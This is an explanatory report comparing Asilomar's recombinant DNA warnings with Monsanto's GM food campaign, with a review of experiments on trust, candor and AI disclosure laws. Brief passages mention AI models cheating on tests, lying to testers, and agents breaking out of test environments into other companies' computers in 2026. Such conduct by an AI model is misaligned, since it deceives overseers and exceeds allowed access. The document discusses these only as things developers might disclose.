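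The NIH issued its guidelines in the summer of 1976. They ranked laboratories from P1, which meant ordinary good practice, to P4, which required airlocks, protective clothing and a shower before leaving. Riskier experiments also had to use weakened bacteria, of which only about one in 100 million should survive outside the laboratory.

### What the warning cost

Harvard wanted to build a P3 laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts. The city's mayor, Alfred Vellucci, held hearings in June 1976 and asked whether such a laboratory belonged in one of the most densely populated cities in the country. The city council imposed a three-month moratorium and appointed a board of residents, including a nun and an engineer, which heard more than 100 hours of testimony. The board recommended allowing the research under somewhat stricter rules than the NIH's, and the council agreed.

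Harvard had not been very candid with its neighbors in Cambridge, so the backlash there may not show that candor does harm. Scheffler (2025), in *Asilomar Goes Underground*, found that the university had announced a public meeting about the laboratory in the classified section of a local newspaper. The notice described plans to "renovate" space for research on cells, tumors and viruses, but did not mention recombinant DNA. Residents were reacting partly to the danger and partly to how little say they had.

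Members of Congress soon sought controls on gene research too, and by 1978 they had introduced 16 bills. Senator Edward Kennedy proposed a commission of 11 members, most of them nonscientists, to license laboratories. Representative Richard Ottinger wanted fines of up to $50,000 and prison terms for breaking the NIH guidelines.

Some of the scientists regretted speaking out. Watson called the moratorium "a silly emotional response." Berg told a television interviewer in March 1977 that the warning had been right "in that time and place," but that he didn't know what he would say if he had to do it again. He wrote to a senator that the whole experience had become "nightmarish and disastrous."

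### Did the threat of laws change what scientists said?

In 1977, scientists who had warned about recombinant DNA began telling politicians that the danger was small. One was Roy Curtiss, a microbiologist in Alabama, who in 1974 had stopped some of his own experiments and circulated a 16-page memorandum arguing for tighter restrictions than Berg's. According to an archive's note on *Letter from Roy Curtiss III to Maxine Singer* (Curtiss, 1977), he came to regard experiments with K-12, the standard laboratory strain of *E. coli*, as harmless. Reason's *The Scientists' Faustian Bargain*, an account hostile to the regulations, reports that 137 scientists at a conference that June signed a letter opposing Kennedy's bill. The geneticist Joshua Lederberg also warned Congress about the danger to scientific freedom (Lederberg, 1977), but he had not changed sides, since he had voted against the Asilomar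 statement.

The scientists had better evidence by then. Experts who met at Falmouth, Massachusetts, in 1977 concluded that K-12 was very unlikely to become an epidemic germ. But Fredrickson noted that a working group had already made similar calculations for Asilomar, where the debate moved too fast for people to think them through. The bills may have given scientists a reason to revisit evidence they had neglected.

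Berg's behavior suggests that politics affected the timing of his statements more than their content. In February 1978 he drafted a revision of his famous letter. The revision said that more than 250 studies had produced "no indication of harm to humans or the environment." He never published it because, according to Distillations, it was no longer needed once Kennedy withdrew support for his own bill. If Berg had only wanted to correct the scientific record, the revision would still have been worth publishing.

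None of this shows that the scientists understated the risk, since there is no sign that they privately feared more than they admitted. Some also consistently objected to laws but not to caution. At the meeting that led to the 1974 letter, Norton Zinder reportedly said that if the group "had any guts at all" it would tell people not to do the experiments. Xconomy's *Amid Gene Editing Worry, A Return To Biotech's 1st "Asilomar Moment"* (2015) reports that three years later he lobbied the governor of New York to veto a restrictive bill, and the governor did. Sam Altman's turn against licensing AI models looks similar, but the biologists could point to hundreds of experiments that had gone safely.

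### Why companies chose the city with the strictest rules

The NIH relaxed its guidelines at the end of 1978, moved nearly all experiments to the lowest level of concern in January 1980, and made the guidelines voluntary in 1981. Boyer's company, Genentech, went public in October 1980, and its share price immediately doubled. Berg learned the same day that he had won a Nobel Prize.

Berg and Singer (1995), in *The recombinant DNA controversy*, concluded that scientists had "benefitted from their forthrightness." Officials had accepted rules they could loosen as knowledge grew, and Congress had passed no restrictive law. But Berg and Singer had organized Asilomar, so they were judging their own decision. Luck also helped. According to Xconomy, Kennedy's legislation died in a House committee partly because two of the chairmen involved disliked each other.

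Scheffler's history of biotechnology companies around Boston is more persuasive, because the companies had money at stake. When Biogen looked for an American laboratory in 1980, it could have avoided Cambridge's rules by settling elsewhere. Its scientists wanted to be near Harvard and MIT, but one of its executives also pointed out that "the battle" had already been fought in Cambridge, while the surrounding towns were unpredictable. Biogen even helped the city restore its ordinance after officials accidentally repealed it.

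Biogen's rival, the Genetics Institute, tried to open a laboratory in Somerville, which had no rules on gene technology because, unlike neighboring Cambridge, it had never debated the subject. The company told the city that the old fears were illusory, and one of its founders offered to swallow anything the laboratory made. About 200 residents came to discuss the plan. An alderman asked how people in Somerville should feel if five years earlier the technique had been "frightening to people of your background." The company gave up on Somerville, met more opposition in Boston, and settled in Cambridge in 1982. That year, nobody came to a Cambridge hearing to oppose Biogen's expansion.

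The alderman's question shows that an early warning can be used against the people who gave it, or against their colleagues, long after they have changed their minds. But Cambridge, which had argued about the risk for months, was easier to work in than the town that heard only reassurance. Cambridge also badly needed jobs and tax revenue, so its residents may have welcomed biotechnology for reasons that had little to do with trust.

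### Monsanto tries to reassure Britain

The American company Monsanto sold soybeans with an added gene that let them survive its weedkiller. British supermarket executives complained that Monsanto had brought them into Europe mixed with ordinary soybeans, which left shoppers no choice. In June 1998, Monsanto began a £1 million advertising campaign in British newspapers. In *counter spun*, a critic's account, Monbiot (1998) observed that the advertisements claimed to invite public debate but aimed "to encourage a positive understanding of food biotechnology."

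According to Powerbase's *Monsanto*, a page on a campaigners' wiki, Britain's advertising regulator later ruled that some of the claims were wrong or misleading. Monsanto had presented its opinions as accepted fact and given the false impression that modified potatoes and tomatoes had been approved for sale in Britain.

Monsanto had hired Stan Greenberg, a pollster for Bill Clinton and Tony Blair, to follow public opinion. Greenpeace obtained his private analysis, and Monsanto confirmed that it was genuine. In *Public rejects genetically modified food*, McCarthy (1998) reported that the share of Britons who found modified foods unacceptable was 35% in 1997, 44% just before the summer campaign and 51% afterward. BioWorld gave the 1997 figure as 38%, and added that the share who were extremely negative had grown from 20% to a third. By either figure, opposition was rising before the first advertisement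 appeared, and the campaign failed to stop it. Greenberg wrote that falling public support had "overwhelmed" the campaign.

His focus groups were even more discouraging. edie's *Leaked memo shows “collapse of public support” for GM crops* quotes him as saying that support went down when he told people British food safety agencies had approved a seed. But 70% of the Members of Parliament he surveyed reacted positively to the foods, so a company that listened mainly to politicians would have badly misjudged shoppers.

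Supermarkets mattered more than either, because they could stop selling modified food. Greenberg interviewed managers at six chains and found them "very open to a moratorium" that would spare them from having to win the public over. European governments were also losing patience, and The Irish Times' *Genetic crop giants begin to feel the frost in Europe* describes how the European Commission gave in to their demands to overhaul the rules. From 1998 to 2004 the European Union approved no new modified crops, a pause known as a de facto moratorium because no law required it.

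In October 1999, Monsanto's chief executive, Robert Shapiro, admitted by video link to a Greenpeace business conference in London that the company had probably "irritated and antagonised more people than it had persuaded," according to The Irish Times' *Monsanto comes clean at a forum of its foes*. The Canadian Encyclopedia's *genetically modified food debate* also quotes him as saying that people had seen the company's confidence as "arrogance and condescension." This did not win over his critics, and Kingsnorth (1999), in *Bob's Box of Tricks*, called sounding contrite "Monsanto's newest public relations ploy."

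The British government held a national debate on genetically modified crops in 2003. A critical article in ColdType noted that the debate had no advertising budget, with public discussions planned in only six towns, and compared it to Monsanto's supposed debate five years earlier. Most participants opposed growing the crops, but they had chosen to take part, so they may not have been typical of the public.

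### What differed besides candor

Recombinant DNA in the 1970s was a laboratory method, so people who feared a laboratory had to persuade a council or a legislature to act. That took months, which gave scientists time to make their case. Modified soybeans were food, and shoppers who distrusted modified food could immediately buy something else.

The speakers also had different interests. Berg and his colleagues were mostly university researchers who slowed their own careers by speaking. David Baltimore, for example, set aside his polio studies. Monsanto was trying to sell its crops, so people had good reason to discount its assurances. Even if Monsanto had described every uncertainty, some shoppers might still have refused to buy them.

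British shoppers also gained little from the soybeans, which mainly made weeding easier for farmers. Recombinant DNA promised new medicines, and Cobb (2025), in *If Anything Can Happen, It Certainly Will*, points out that genetically engineered microbes now make insulin. But engineered insulin reached patients only in 1982, after the NIH had relaxed its rules. That was too late to explain the biologists' success in the 1970s, though the hope of a benefit may have helped them.

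Monsanto also had bad timing. Its soybeans reached Britain in 1996, the year the government admitted that mad cow disease had probably infected people. That admission may be why official approval made Greenberg's focus groups more suspicious. The link was prominent enough that a UK Parliament study of newspaper coverage in 1999 counted mentions of the disease in articles about modified food. Reuters Events concluded that Monsanto had faced a "perfect storm" that would have hurt any company, though it also made avoidable mistakes.

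The best reason to doubt that reassurance ruined Monsanto is that the company prospered in the United States, where it sold much the same product as elsewhere with no more candor. According to International Information Programs, farmers had planted four million acres of modified crops in 1995. By 1998 the world total was 70 million, double the previous year's, and most of it was in the United States. American shoppers had heard little about the risks and often didn't know they were eating the crops. Reassurance, or silence, seems to fail mainly where people are already suspicious.

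Openness also had a lasting drawback. Berg and Singer complained that regulators still treated the technique's products as special twenty years later because the debate in the 1970s had focused on how new it was. A plant with one known genetic change faced stricter requirements than a conventionally bred plant with many unknown ones. Companies that later used the technique had to follow rules that the biologists had mostly escaped.

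The contrast suggests that a field can survive warning the public about its own risks, even when the warning leads to hearings and bills, and that advertising is unlikely to rescue a product people already distrust. It doesn't show that Monsanto would have won Europe over by being frank, or that Berg would have failed by keeping quiet.

### Who got to decide at Asilomar

Critics argue that the scientists at Asilomar were open about one question, whether experiments might make people ill, and kept control of the rest. They did not discuss whether anyone should engineer human genes or how armies might use the technique. Berg and Singer confirmed that they had left ethics out deliberately, partly for lack of time and partly because such uses seemed remote. The activist group Science for the People sent an open letter saying that molecular biologists could not regulate the work wisely on their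 own. Organizers handed it out, but the conference did not formally discuss it. Alexander Capron, one of the lawyers present, told the scientists that their group was "not competent" to weigh the risks against the benefits, because that was a decision for society.

This criticism was prominent at Asilomar's fiftieth anniversary in 2025. Hurlbut's *Taking responsibility* (2025) argued that scientists who govern themselves may win the public's acquiescence and protect their independence for a while, but that self-governance has eventually produced "reactive distrust." If he is right, the hostility to modified crops may be partly a delayed result of Asilomar. That would be hard to prove, since Europeans in 1998 had more recent reasons for distrust. Making Science Public's *Asilomar 1975 and 2025* (2026) is more sympathetic, and treats the original conference as a public act in which scientists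 took on responsibility in front of witnesses.

Bossu (2025) noted in *The Asilomar 2025 conference, a pipe dream* that participants in the anniversary meeting, unlike those at the original, failed to produce a joint statement. Luis Campos, the historian who organized the anniversary meeting, told Distillations that he saw similarities between the old controversy and the one over AI, which is also powerful and potentially hazardous. He thought people should recover the feeling of a time when experts disagreed and were still changing their minds.

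*The Asilomar Conference* (Grace, 2015), a report for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, made a more detailed comparison ten years earlier. Katja Grace thought the risks of recombinant DNA were probably less novel than those of AI, because a new germ would still resemble known germs. She also found that leading biologists had supported the warnings about DNA more strongly than leading AI researchers then supported warnings about AI. That difference has since narrowed, now that the heads of several AI companies have warned of extinction.

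Hurlbut's criticism also applies to AI developers. When Dario Amodei or Demis Hassabis describes a danger and proposes how to manage it, he is open about the risk but also influences which remedies people consider. Voters might accept this for now and resent it later, especially if the debate about safety leaves out their jobs.

### What the two episodes predict for AI developers

If these cases are a guide, a developer that warns early can expect trouble at first and more workable rules later, while one that reassures a suspicious public can expect little progress. Both predictions could be wrong.

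| Developer's choice | Prediction | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Warns early | Lawmakers and towns propose restrictions within about three years | Restrictions come no faster than where developers stayed quiet |
| Warns early | If testing later shows little danger, the rules loosen within several years | Strict rules remain a decade after the danger proves small |
| Warns early | Places that have debated the risk openly become easier to work in | Those places stay more hostile than places that held no debate |
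| Reassures a suspicious public | Opposition keeps rising during the campaign | Opposition falls faster than in similar places without a campaign |
| Reassures a suspicious public | An official's approval does little to help | People who hear of the approval become clearly more favorable |
| Reassures, then apologizes | Critics dismiss the apology as public relations | Hostility falls soon after the apology and stays lower |

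OpenAI's optimism about jobs since May 2026 offers a partial test of whether reassurance works. If fewer Americans come to expect job losses from AI while unemployment stays low, the low unemployment could be the reason. It would be much better evidence for reassurance if this expectation became less common among people who had seen OpenAI's message, but not among similar people who hadn't.

No AI developer closely matches Berg's group. The biologists stopped the experiments they were worried about before anyone had been hurt, and nearly everyone else in the field stopped too. AI developers have mostly warned about their models while continuing to build them. Anthropic's pause in releasing advanced models comes closer, but it began years after the company's first warnings and covers releases rather than research.

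The biologists were also lucky that the danger turned out to be small. Berg and Singer wrote that after millions of experiments, nobody had documented any harm to public health from the technique. This allowed the scientists to withdraw their warning honestly and the NIH to relax its rules. In 2026, AI agents broke out of test environments and into other companies' computers. If such evidence keeps accumulating, a developer that warned early should expect stricter rules, and the history of recombinant DNA offers little evidence of how the public would then treat that developer.

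## Does admitting a risk win trust or lose it?

An admission can win or lose trust, depending on what would have happened otherwise. People usually trust a speaker a little less after he admits a fault than if they had never heard of it. But they tend to trust him more than if someone else had exposed it, or if he had made a confident statement that proved wrong. Most of the evidence comes from experiments with messages about vaccines, official statistics and invented scandals. Experimenters can test the effect of candor by giving similar people different messages about the same facts. That effect is harder to isolate in the histories of Asilomar and Monsanto, which differed in many other ways.

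### Why bad news counts for more

Slovic (1993), in *Perceived risk, trust, and democracy*, argued that trust is much easier to destroy than to create. In the experiment behind this claim, 103 students imagined living near a nuclear power plant and rated how strongly each of 45 news events would change their trust in its managers. Bad news, such as officials covering up a safety problem, had a much stronger effect than good news, such as a year without reported problems.

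Slovic suggested several reasons why trust is easier to lose than to win. Bad news is usually a definite event, like an accident, while good news is often the absence of one. People also find sources of bad news more credible. And those who distrust a company tend to avoid contact with it that might change their minds.

Only one piece of good news had a large effect. The students said they would trust the plant much more if a board of local citizens and environmentalists monitored it and had legal authority to shut it down.

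When a company admits a fault, the public gets bad news about the fault and good news about the company's honesty. The students in Slovic's study rated events one at a time, so we can't tell from their ratings which would affect trust more.

### How to admit uncertainty

Many experts fear that people will see an admission of uncertainty as a sign of incompetence. Van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues tested this in four online experiments with 4,249 people (*The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers*, 2020). In the first experiment, one group read only a single figure, such as 1,484,000 unemployed people in Britain. A second group also saw a range, from 1,413,000 to 1,555,000. A third group read that the figure "could be somewhat higher or lower."

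The researchers measured effects using *d*, the difference between two groups' averages divided by how much individuals typically vary. A *d* of 0.2 is usually considered small and 0.5 medium. The combined results below compare expressing uncertainty with expressing none.

| How the writer stated the uncertainty | Trust in the number | Trust in the source |
|---|---|---|
| As a range | −0.15 | −0.03 |
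| In words | −0.55 | −0.21 |

Giving a range barely affected trust in the number and had no detectable effect on trust in the people who produced it. Vague words reduced trust more. The fourth experiment used migration figures, which are politically contested in Britain. People hostile to immigration trusted the figures less to begin with, but mentioning uncertainty didn't affect them any differently from other people.

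The same team then tested this on the BBC News website, where 1,531 readers answered questions about an article on unemployment. Adding "between 3.7% and 4.1%" after the official rate of 3.9% did not measurably reduce trust in the figure or the statisticians. *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust* (Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues, 2023) reported a similar result with COVID-19 statistics and 10,519 people.

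These small averages may combine opposite reactions. According to the review *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science*, earlier studies of environmental risks found that giving a range made the speaker seem honest and competent to 25% to 49% of people, and dishonest and incompetent to 8% to 20%.

For AI developers, the lesson applies best to test results. A system card could report that a model cheated in 12% of tests, and give a range around that figure, with little risk to the company's reputation. The lesson applies less well to forecasts, because van der Bles and her colleagues studied uncertainty about present facts, such as how many people are unemployed now. Nobody can measure the chance of human extinction in that way. Still, the results give executives a reason to avoid vague phrases like Dario Amodei's "decent possibility" of lasting job loss, since such wording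 seems to reduce trust more than numbers do.

### When a confident statement turns out wrong

Expressing uncertainty may help a speaker most when new facts later contradict what they said. In *Negative consequences of failing to communicate uncertainties during a pandemic*, Batteux, Bilovich and colleagues (2022) asked 328 British adults to imagine a government representative announcing a COVID-19 vaccine. Half read that the vaccine was 60% effective and would let the government lift restrictions. The others read that it was between 50% and 70% effective, that the data didn't allow a more precise estimate, and that restrictions might end. Both groups then read that, according to better research, the vaccine was closer to 40% effective.

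At first, both groups trusted the representative equally. After the bad news, trust fell in both groups, but it fell further among people who had heard the confident version (*d* = 0.34). The new figure was outside the cautious speaker's range too, so both speakers had been wrong, though the cautious one had warned people that he might be.

The participants were reacting to a story, and the confident version also contained bigger promises, so we can't attribute the whole difference to the missing range. But the result fits the sense of betrayal in Britain after officials' reassurances about beef proved wrong. It also suggests that if unemployment rose, Sam Altman would lose more trust for his optimism about jobs than he would have for a forecast with a range.

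### When openness lowers sales and raises trust

In *Transparent communication about negative features of COVID-19 vaccines*, Petersen, Bor and colleagues (2021) ran experiments with more than 13,000 Americans and Danes, comparing vague, reassuring messages about vaccines with messages that openly described either good or bad features. Messages that were open about a vaccine's drawbacks made people less willing to take it but increased their trust in the health authorities. Vague messages lowered trust and strengthened belief in conspiracy theories, without making people more willing to be vaccinated.

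In Aarhus University's *Why we need to talk openly about vaccine side effects*, Petersen explained that vague messages make people feel they may be misled. A doctor can discuss a known side effect with someone who hesitates because of it, but someone who suspects a cover-up is harder to persuade.

This trade-off is worse for an AI developer. Health authorities can accept fewer vaccinations now because they will need people's trust in the next epidemic. A company that loses customers now may not survive long enough to benefit from their trust later, and an executive who is about to sell shares may not care about that benefit.

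Other studies of vaccine messages found smaller benefits, or harm. Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health summarized a British trial in which researchers rewrote a persuasive vaccine message to present the benefits, risks and uncertainties evenly. The first experiment included 2,928 adults, according to the Communication Initiative. Readers overall found the balanced message no less trustworthy, and those with neutral or negative views of the vaccine found it slightly more so. This is mildly encouraging for a disliked industry, because the balanced message did best with readers who didn't already favor the vaccine.

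On the other side, the University of Copenhagen's *Uncertainty-based communication fuels vaccine scepticism* (2026) describes a study of how the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention changed its wording about vaccines in 2025. The researchers concluded that even subtle changes significantly affected how people saw both vaccines and the authorities. However, expressing doubt is candid only if the speaker has good grounds for it, since exaggerating doubt misleads people as much as hiding it.

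### Confessing before someone else tells

Lawyers call it "stealing thunder" when a defendant reveals damaging evidence about himself before the prosecutor can. In *Softening the blow*, Fennis and Stroebe (2013) tested whether this works for companies. They gave 65 Dutch students a news story about a cholesterol drug that caused headaches. In one version the drug's maker announced the problem, and in the other an outside agency discovered it. The students could then order a free health CD-ROM from the same company. Of those who read that the company had announced the problem itself, 59% ordered the CD-ROM, compared with 13% of the others.

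Two more experiments, with 71 and 74 students, concerned a chemical spill in the Rhine and an insurer that wrongly rejected claims. Confessing first helped companies with a bad reputation but made no difference to those with a good one. Fennis and Stroebe explained that people expect a company to protect itself, so when it confesses they are surprised and conclude that it is honest. The surprise is greater when they think badly of the company. This is encouraging for AI developers, though the benefit was limited. After the chemical spill, companies that confessed scored an average of 2.81 out of 5 for trustworthiness, compared with 2.54 for those exposed by others.

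Samples this small can exaggerate an effect. In *Disclosure and identification information increase the benefits of stealing thunder*, Vaughan-Johnston, Guyer and colleagues (2024) combined the results of six of their own experiments, including some that had found little effect, for a total of 1,573 people. In the main experiment, Canadian students read about a politician who campaigned against corruption and then accepted a prohibited donation. They rated his trustworthiness at 3.76 out of 9 when a committee exposed him and 4.75 when he confessed. When he also explained that he didn't want to break the public's trust, the rating rose to 5.63.

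Across all six experiments, confessing had a real but small benefit, with a correlation of 0.13 between confessing and trustworthiness. Explaining the confession added a further benefit about half as large, judging by the paper's test statistics. Vaughan-Johnston and his colleagues also cite research showing that people give more credit for a confession when nobody was likely to discover the fault. That supports the idea that developers gain little credit for disclosing incidents that outsiders were already investigating, such as the attack on Hugging Face.

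Stealing thunder, or disclosing a problem before others do, can fail when people recognize it as a tactic. *Weathering the crisis* (2016) reports an experiment in which it worked when people weren't explicitly aware that the message was meant to persuade them. Many Americans already suspect AI companies of using fear as marketing, so they may see an admission of risk as an attempt to persuade them.

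All these experiments compare confession with exposure, not with a secret that is never discovered, which is what a company usually hopes for. Such an experiment would probably favor silence. *Uneven Use, Similar Trust Generative AI in Denmark and Romania* (2026) describes 13 experiments by Schilke and Reimann in which people who disclosed that they had used AI were trusted less for saying so. In the earlier comparison between silence and candor, the research suggests that exposure does more damage than confession (*L* is larger than *k*) but leaves open how likely exposure is (*q*).

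### Hazard and outrage

Peter Sandman, a risk communication consultant, has long advised companies to admit their faults. He divides risk into hazard, the harm something is likely to do, and outrage, everything about it that makes people angry. People are more outraged when they didn't choose a risk, can't control it, think it unfair or distrust whoever is responsible. For example, the hazard from a data center may be a slightly higher electricity bill, while the outrage comes from learning that the town council approved it without asking anyone.

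Sandman argues that outrage influences the public's response more than hazard does, so a company can't calm people by reciting statistics. He tells companies to acknowledge past misbehavior and current problems, because critics no longer need to shout about what a company has already admitted. He also tells companies to share control with their critics and let outsiders hold them accountable.

Sandman et al. (1993) tested part of this theory in three experiments with invented news stories in which a government agency either responded to citizens' concerns or brushed them off. In the first two experiments, people saw more risk when the stories described meetings full of distrust and controversy. In the third, about a chemical spill, the agency's behavior affected how risky the spill seemed to readers, but not what they said they would do about it. The seriousness of the spill and the amount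 of technical detail made little difference to how risky it seemed.

The experiments support the claim that outrage matters, but they are less informative about admitting a fault because the agency's offense was ignoring people. When Sandman put the paper, *Agency Communication, Community Outrage, and Perception of Risk*, on his website, he wrote that his claim about outrage rested on two decades of consulting and "a scant handful of empirical research studies." A consultant sees many real disputes that no laboratory could reproduce, but he can't see what would have happened if his clients had ignored his advice. Companies that hire someone like Sandman may also already be more willing than others to admit fault.

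The studies of stealing thunder are better evidence for his advice, but they also give reason not to expect too much from it. The vaccine experiments support his claim about trust but not his claim about sales. The sociologist Allan Mazur, whose view the 1993 paper discusses, shared the view of Kasperson and colleagues that coverage itself can alarm people, so a long and honest explanation might backfire.

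Sandman's method for reducing outrage is meant for cases where people are more upset than the hazard justifies. When the hazard is serious and people are calm, he recommends alarming them. Which approach suits AI depends on how dangerous AI is, which people disagree about. A developer that used his method to calm the public about a real danger could gain trust it didn't deserve.

### Do extinction warnings distract people from other harms?

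If warnings about extinction made people forget about layoffs or biased software, a developer could seem candid while drawing attention away from the harm it was already doing. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested whether such warnings distract people in three experiments with 10,800 participants in the United States and Britain. Each participant read five headlines about catastrophic risks, immediate harms or benefits, or read no headlines.

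Headlines about catastrophe made people think AI was more capable of causing one, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. The headlines did not reduce concern about AI's capacity for immediate harm, and may have raised it slightly. In the second experiment, people who had read about catastrophe thought immediate harms would matter less if they happened, by 0.42 points out of ten. This result narrowly missed statistical significance after a correction for the number of tests, and did not recur in the third experiment, which had 4,800 people.

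The experiments took place between February and June 2024 and measured people's opinions just after they had read a few headlines. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) observes that the experiments don't show what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention. Kayser-Bril's complaint about the European Union was mainly about those things, so the experiments don't refute it.

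Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), from a group of advocacy and campaign organizations, tested which warnings move people and found that they become more concerned about AI when they hear about threats to jobs, relationships and mental health. They argued that extinction is too remote from most people's lives, and too unpleasant to think about, to keep them engaged. Ten months later, Jacob Coxon's warning of extinction reached a very large audience, but that doesn't show that people will stay interested.

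In the summer of 2026, the consultancy Engagious ran focus groups in which conservatives and liberals turned a dial as they listened to messages about AI. Its report, *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026), recommends starting with current problems such as jobs and harm to children, then discussing the Hugging Face attack, and only then future catastrophes. This advice may help win support for safety rules, but it doesn't show whether people would trust an AI developer to deliver the message.

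### The speaker's bind

People have a reason to discount whatever an AI executive says about risk. They can dismiss his assurances that AI is safe because he has a product to sell. If he warns that it could kill everyone, the obvious response, as Axios put it, is to ask why he is racing to build it, and people may conclude that he is a hypocrite or that the warning is an advertisement. Asking for regulation doesn't solve this problem either. Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026) reports that 43% of 1,690 adults thought rules drafted by the industry would mainly benefit the companies, while 9% thought they would mainly protect the public.

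Fennis and Stroebe's explanation helps show why people give general warnings so little credit. A confession persuades people when it seems to hurt the person making it. "AI could end humanity" may not seem to hurt a developer, since it also implies that the product is extremely powerful. "Our newest model lied to its testers" is more obviously damaging. People are therefore more likely to believe a developer about a specific fault in its own model than about the dangers of AI in general, although executives discuss the general dangers more freely.

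The charge of hypocrisy is harder to answer, because a developer that warns about its next model is announcing that it intends to go ahead with it. The hypocritical politician in Vaughan-Johnston's main experiment was confessing to something in the past. He also returned the money, but the pooled results suggest that confession helped about as much when the wrongdoer made no amends.

Researchers could measure how much the speaker matters by attributing the same warning to different people. *Data for: Who Defines the Risks of Artificial Intelligence?* (Zhang, 2026) contains the raw data from such an experiment, conducted in April 2026 with 635 Chinese adults. Information about AI came from one of six sources, including scientists, governments, AI companies and an AI, and participants rated the information's credibility and their own fear of AI. A similar experiment in the United States would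 be more informative about the backlash there, especially if it also varied whether the company was still building the technology it warned about.

### What could make a developer believable

An action is persuasive when an insincere company would be unwilling to take it. Suppose that convincing the public its model is safe would be worth $200 million to a developer. An advertising campaign costs $50 million whether or not the model is safe, so even a developer with a dangerous model would gain by advertising. The developer could instead invite outside auditors, who cost $10 million and have a 50% chance of finding a serious flaw if there is one. Being found out would cost the developer $1 billion. The audit is convincing because a developer with a safe model expects to gain $190 million from it, while one that knows its model is dangerous expects to lose $410 million.

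Audits win trust only if the auditors are competent, independent, and free to publish what they find. The students in Slovic's study responded so strongly to the citizens' board because it could close the plant. Evaluators who have full access to an AI company but can't stop a release or speak publicly will probably reassure people much less. The public appears to want such checks. In a Verasight survey, 89% supported independent review of the most powerful systems before release, though people readily agree with a safety measure when a survey doesn't mention its downsides.

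To make a warning believable, a developer has to give up something it would keep if it weren't worried, for example by delaying a profitable model. Anthropic's pause in releasing advanced models fits, but it would be more convincing if outsiders could verify what prompted it and how much revenue it cost. The same applies to employees. Coxon gave up his Anthropic shares, while Drake Thomas said only that he would trade his for a better chance of survival. Thomas may be just as sincere, but strangers have less reason to believe him.

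Developers could also make statements against their own interest more often and more specifically. A company that admits a flaw could explain how its staff found it and what they still don't know. It could also make forecasts precise enough to be proved wrong, such as a range for unemployment in 2028. None of this would satisfy people who object to building advanced AI at all, because honesty doesn't address their complaint.

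### Years of statements from a disliked industry

Most of these experiments tested how strangers reacted to one message, often from an invented company, within minutes of reading it. AI developers have been making statements for years, and their critics remember them. Someone who has heard Altman warn about extinction, oppose licensing and then call for slower development may judge his next admission by that history. Repeated admissions might build trust, or they might make a company look as if it keeps losing control.

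Surveys about the pandemic give limited evidence of what happens over a longer period. *The impact of nontransparent health communication during the COVID-19 pandemic* surveyed 763 people who were hesitant about COVID-19 vaccines. Almost 35% said that what scientists and politicians had told them made them more skeptical of vaccines in general. Of those, about 61% felt that important information had been missing, and about 91% blamed messages they couldn't understand. But people's explanations of their own opinions are often unreliable. When the same people ranked specific messages, they found a fully transparent one no more trustworthy than one that left out the harms.

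A better test would follow the same people for a year or more. Researchers could randomly assign people to receive either a developer's frank statements or its reassuring ones, then measure trust after each real incident. Measuring trust after incidents would matter because, in the experiment by Batteux and colleagues, the cautious speaker had no advantage until the bad news arrived.

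## Do laws and lawsuits make developers disclose more or less?

People who don't trust a company's statements can ask lawmakers to make it report what it knows, or they can sue. A reporting law should increase disclosure, but the threat of a lawsuit could increase or reduce it. That threat gives a company a reason to reveal a danger before somebody gets hurt, but the warning also gives the company's opponents evidence that it knew about the danger.

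### What compulsory reporting did to polluters

The best-studied law of this kind concerns toxic chemicals. In December 1984, gas from a Union Carbide pesticide plant killed thousands of people in Bhopal, India. The following summer, a leak at the company's plant in Institute, West Virginia, sent more than 100 people to the hospital. Congress responded in 1986 with a law that makes factories report every year how much of each listed chemical they release. The law doesn't limit those releases, but the government publishes the figures for every factory as the Toxics Release Inventory.

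The economist James Hamilton found that companies in the inventory lost an average of $4.1 million in stock market value on the day the first figures came out in June 1989. Shameek Konar and Mark Cohen later found that the 40 companies whose shares fell most subsequently cut their emissions more than others in their industries. By the government's count, releases of the chemicals listed from the start fell by about 45% between 1988 and 1999.

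Some of the reported decline was not a real drop in pollution. Scott de Marchi and Hamilton found that large reported drops in some chemicals, including lead, did not match measurements from government air monitors. Factories also don't have to report a chemical if they use less than a certain amount, so a plant that cuts its use from 10,100 pounds to 9,900 can disappear from the inventory while polluting almost as much. Lori Bennear estimated that such disappearances could explain as much as 40% of the reported decline in Massachusetts. Other environmental rules were also getting stricter during the 1990s.

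Even so, the inventory made companies disclose information they had mostly kept private, and it probably made some of them pollute less. It worked because anyone could compare factories' numbers. The new AI laws instead mostly require written descriptions, and keep many of the most interesting reports confidential.

### What AI developers must report

California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed SB 53 in September 2025. As Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* explains, the law was the first by a state aimed specifically at the safety and transparency of the most advanced models. Large developers must publish a framework explaining how they assess and manage catastrophic risks, publish a report with each new model the law covers, and tell the state about serious incidents. Morrison Foerster (2025) noted that the state's attorney general can seek civil penalties from companies that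 don't comply.

New York's RAISE Act is similar but doesn't take effect until January 1, 2027. The European Union's AI Act has applied to general-purpose models since August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to fine their developers since August 2026.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing power used in training | More than 10^26 operations | More than 10^26 operations | More than 10^25 operations for the strictest duties |
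| Company size | Fullest duties above $500 million in annual revenue | Similar revenue threshold | No revenue threshold |
| Deadline for reporting a serious incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger | 72 hours | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under a voluntary code |
| Main recipient | California's Office of Emergency Services | An office in the Department of Financial Services | The Commission's AI Office |
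| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |

The European penalty is by far the largest. A developer with annual revenue of $30 billion could owe up to 3% of it ($900 million) in Europe, but at most 0.003% for a single violation in California.

New York gives developers less time than California to report an incident, but its deadline can fall later because the two periods start at different times. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025), California counts from the day a developer discovers an incident, and New York from the day it determines that one has occurred. If a developer discovers something on March 1 and decides on March 25 that it qualifies, the deadline would be March 16 in California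 and March 28 in New York.

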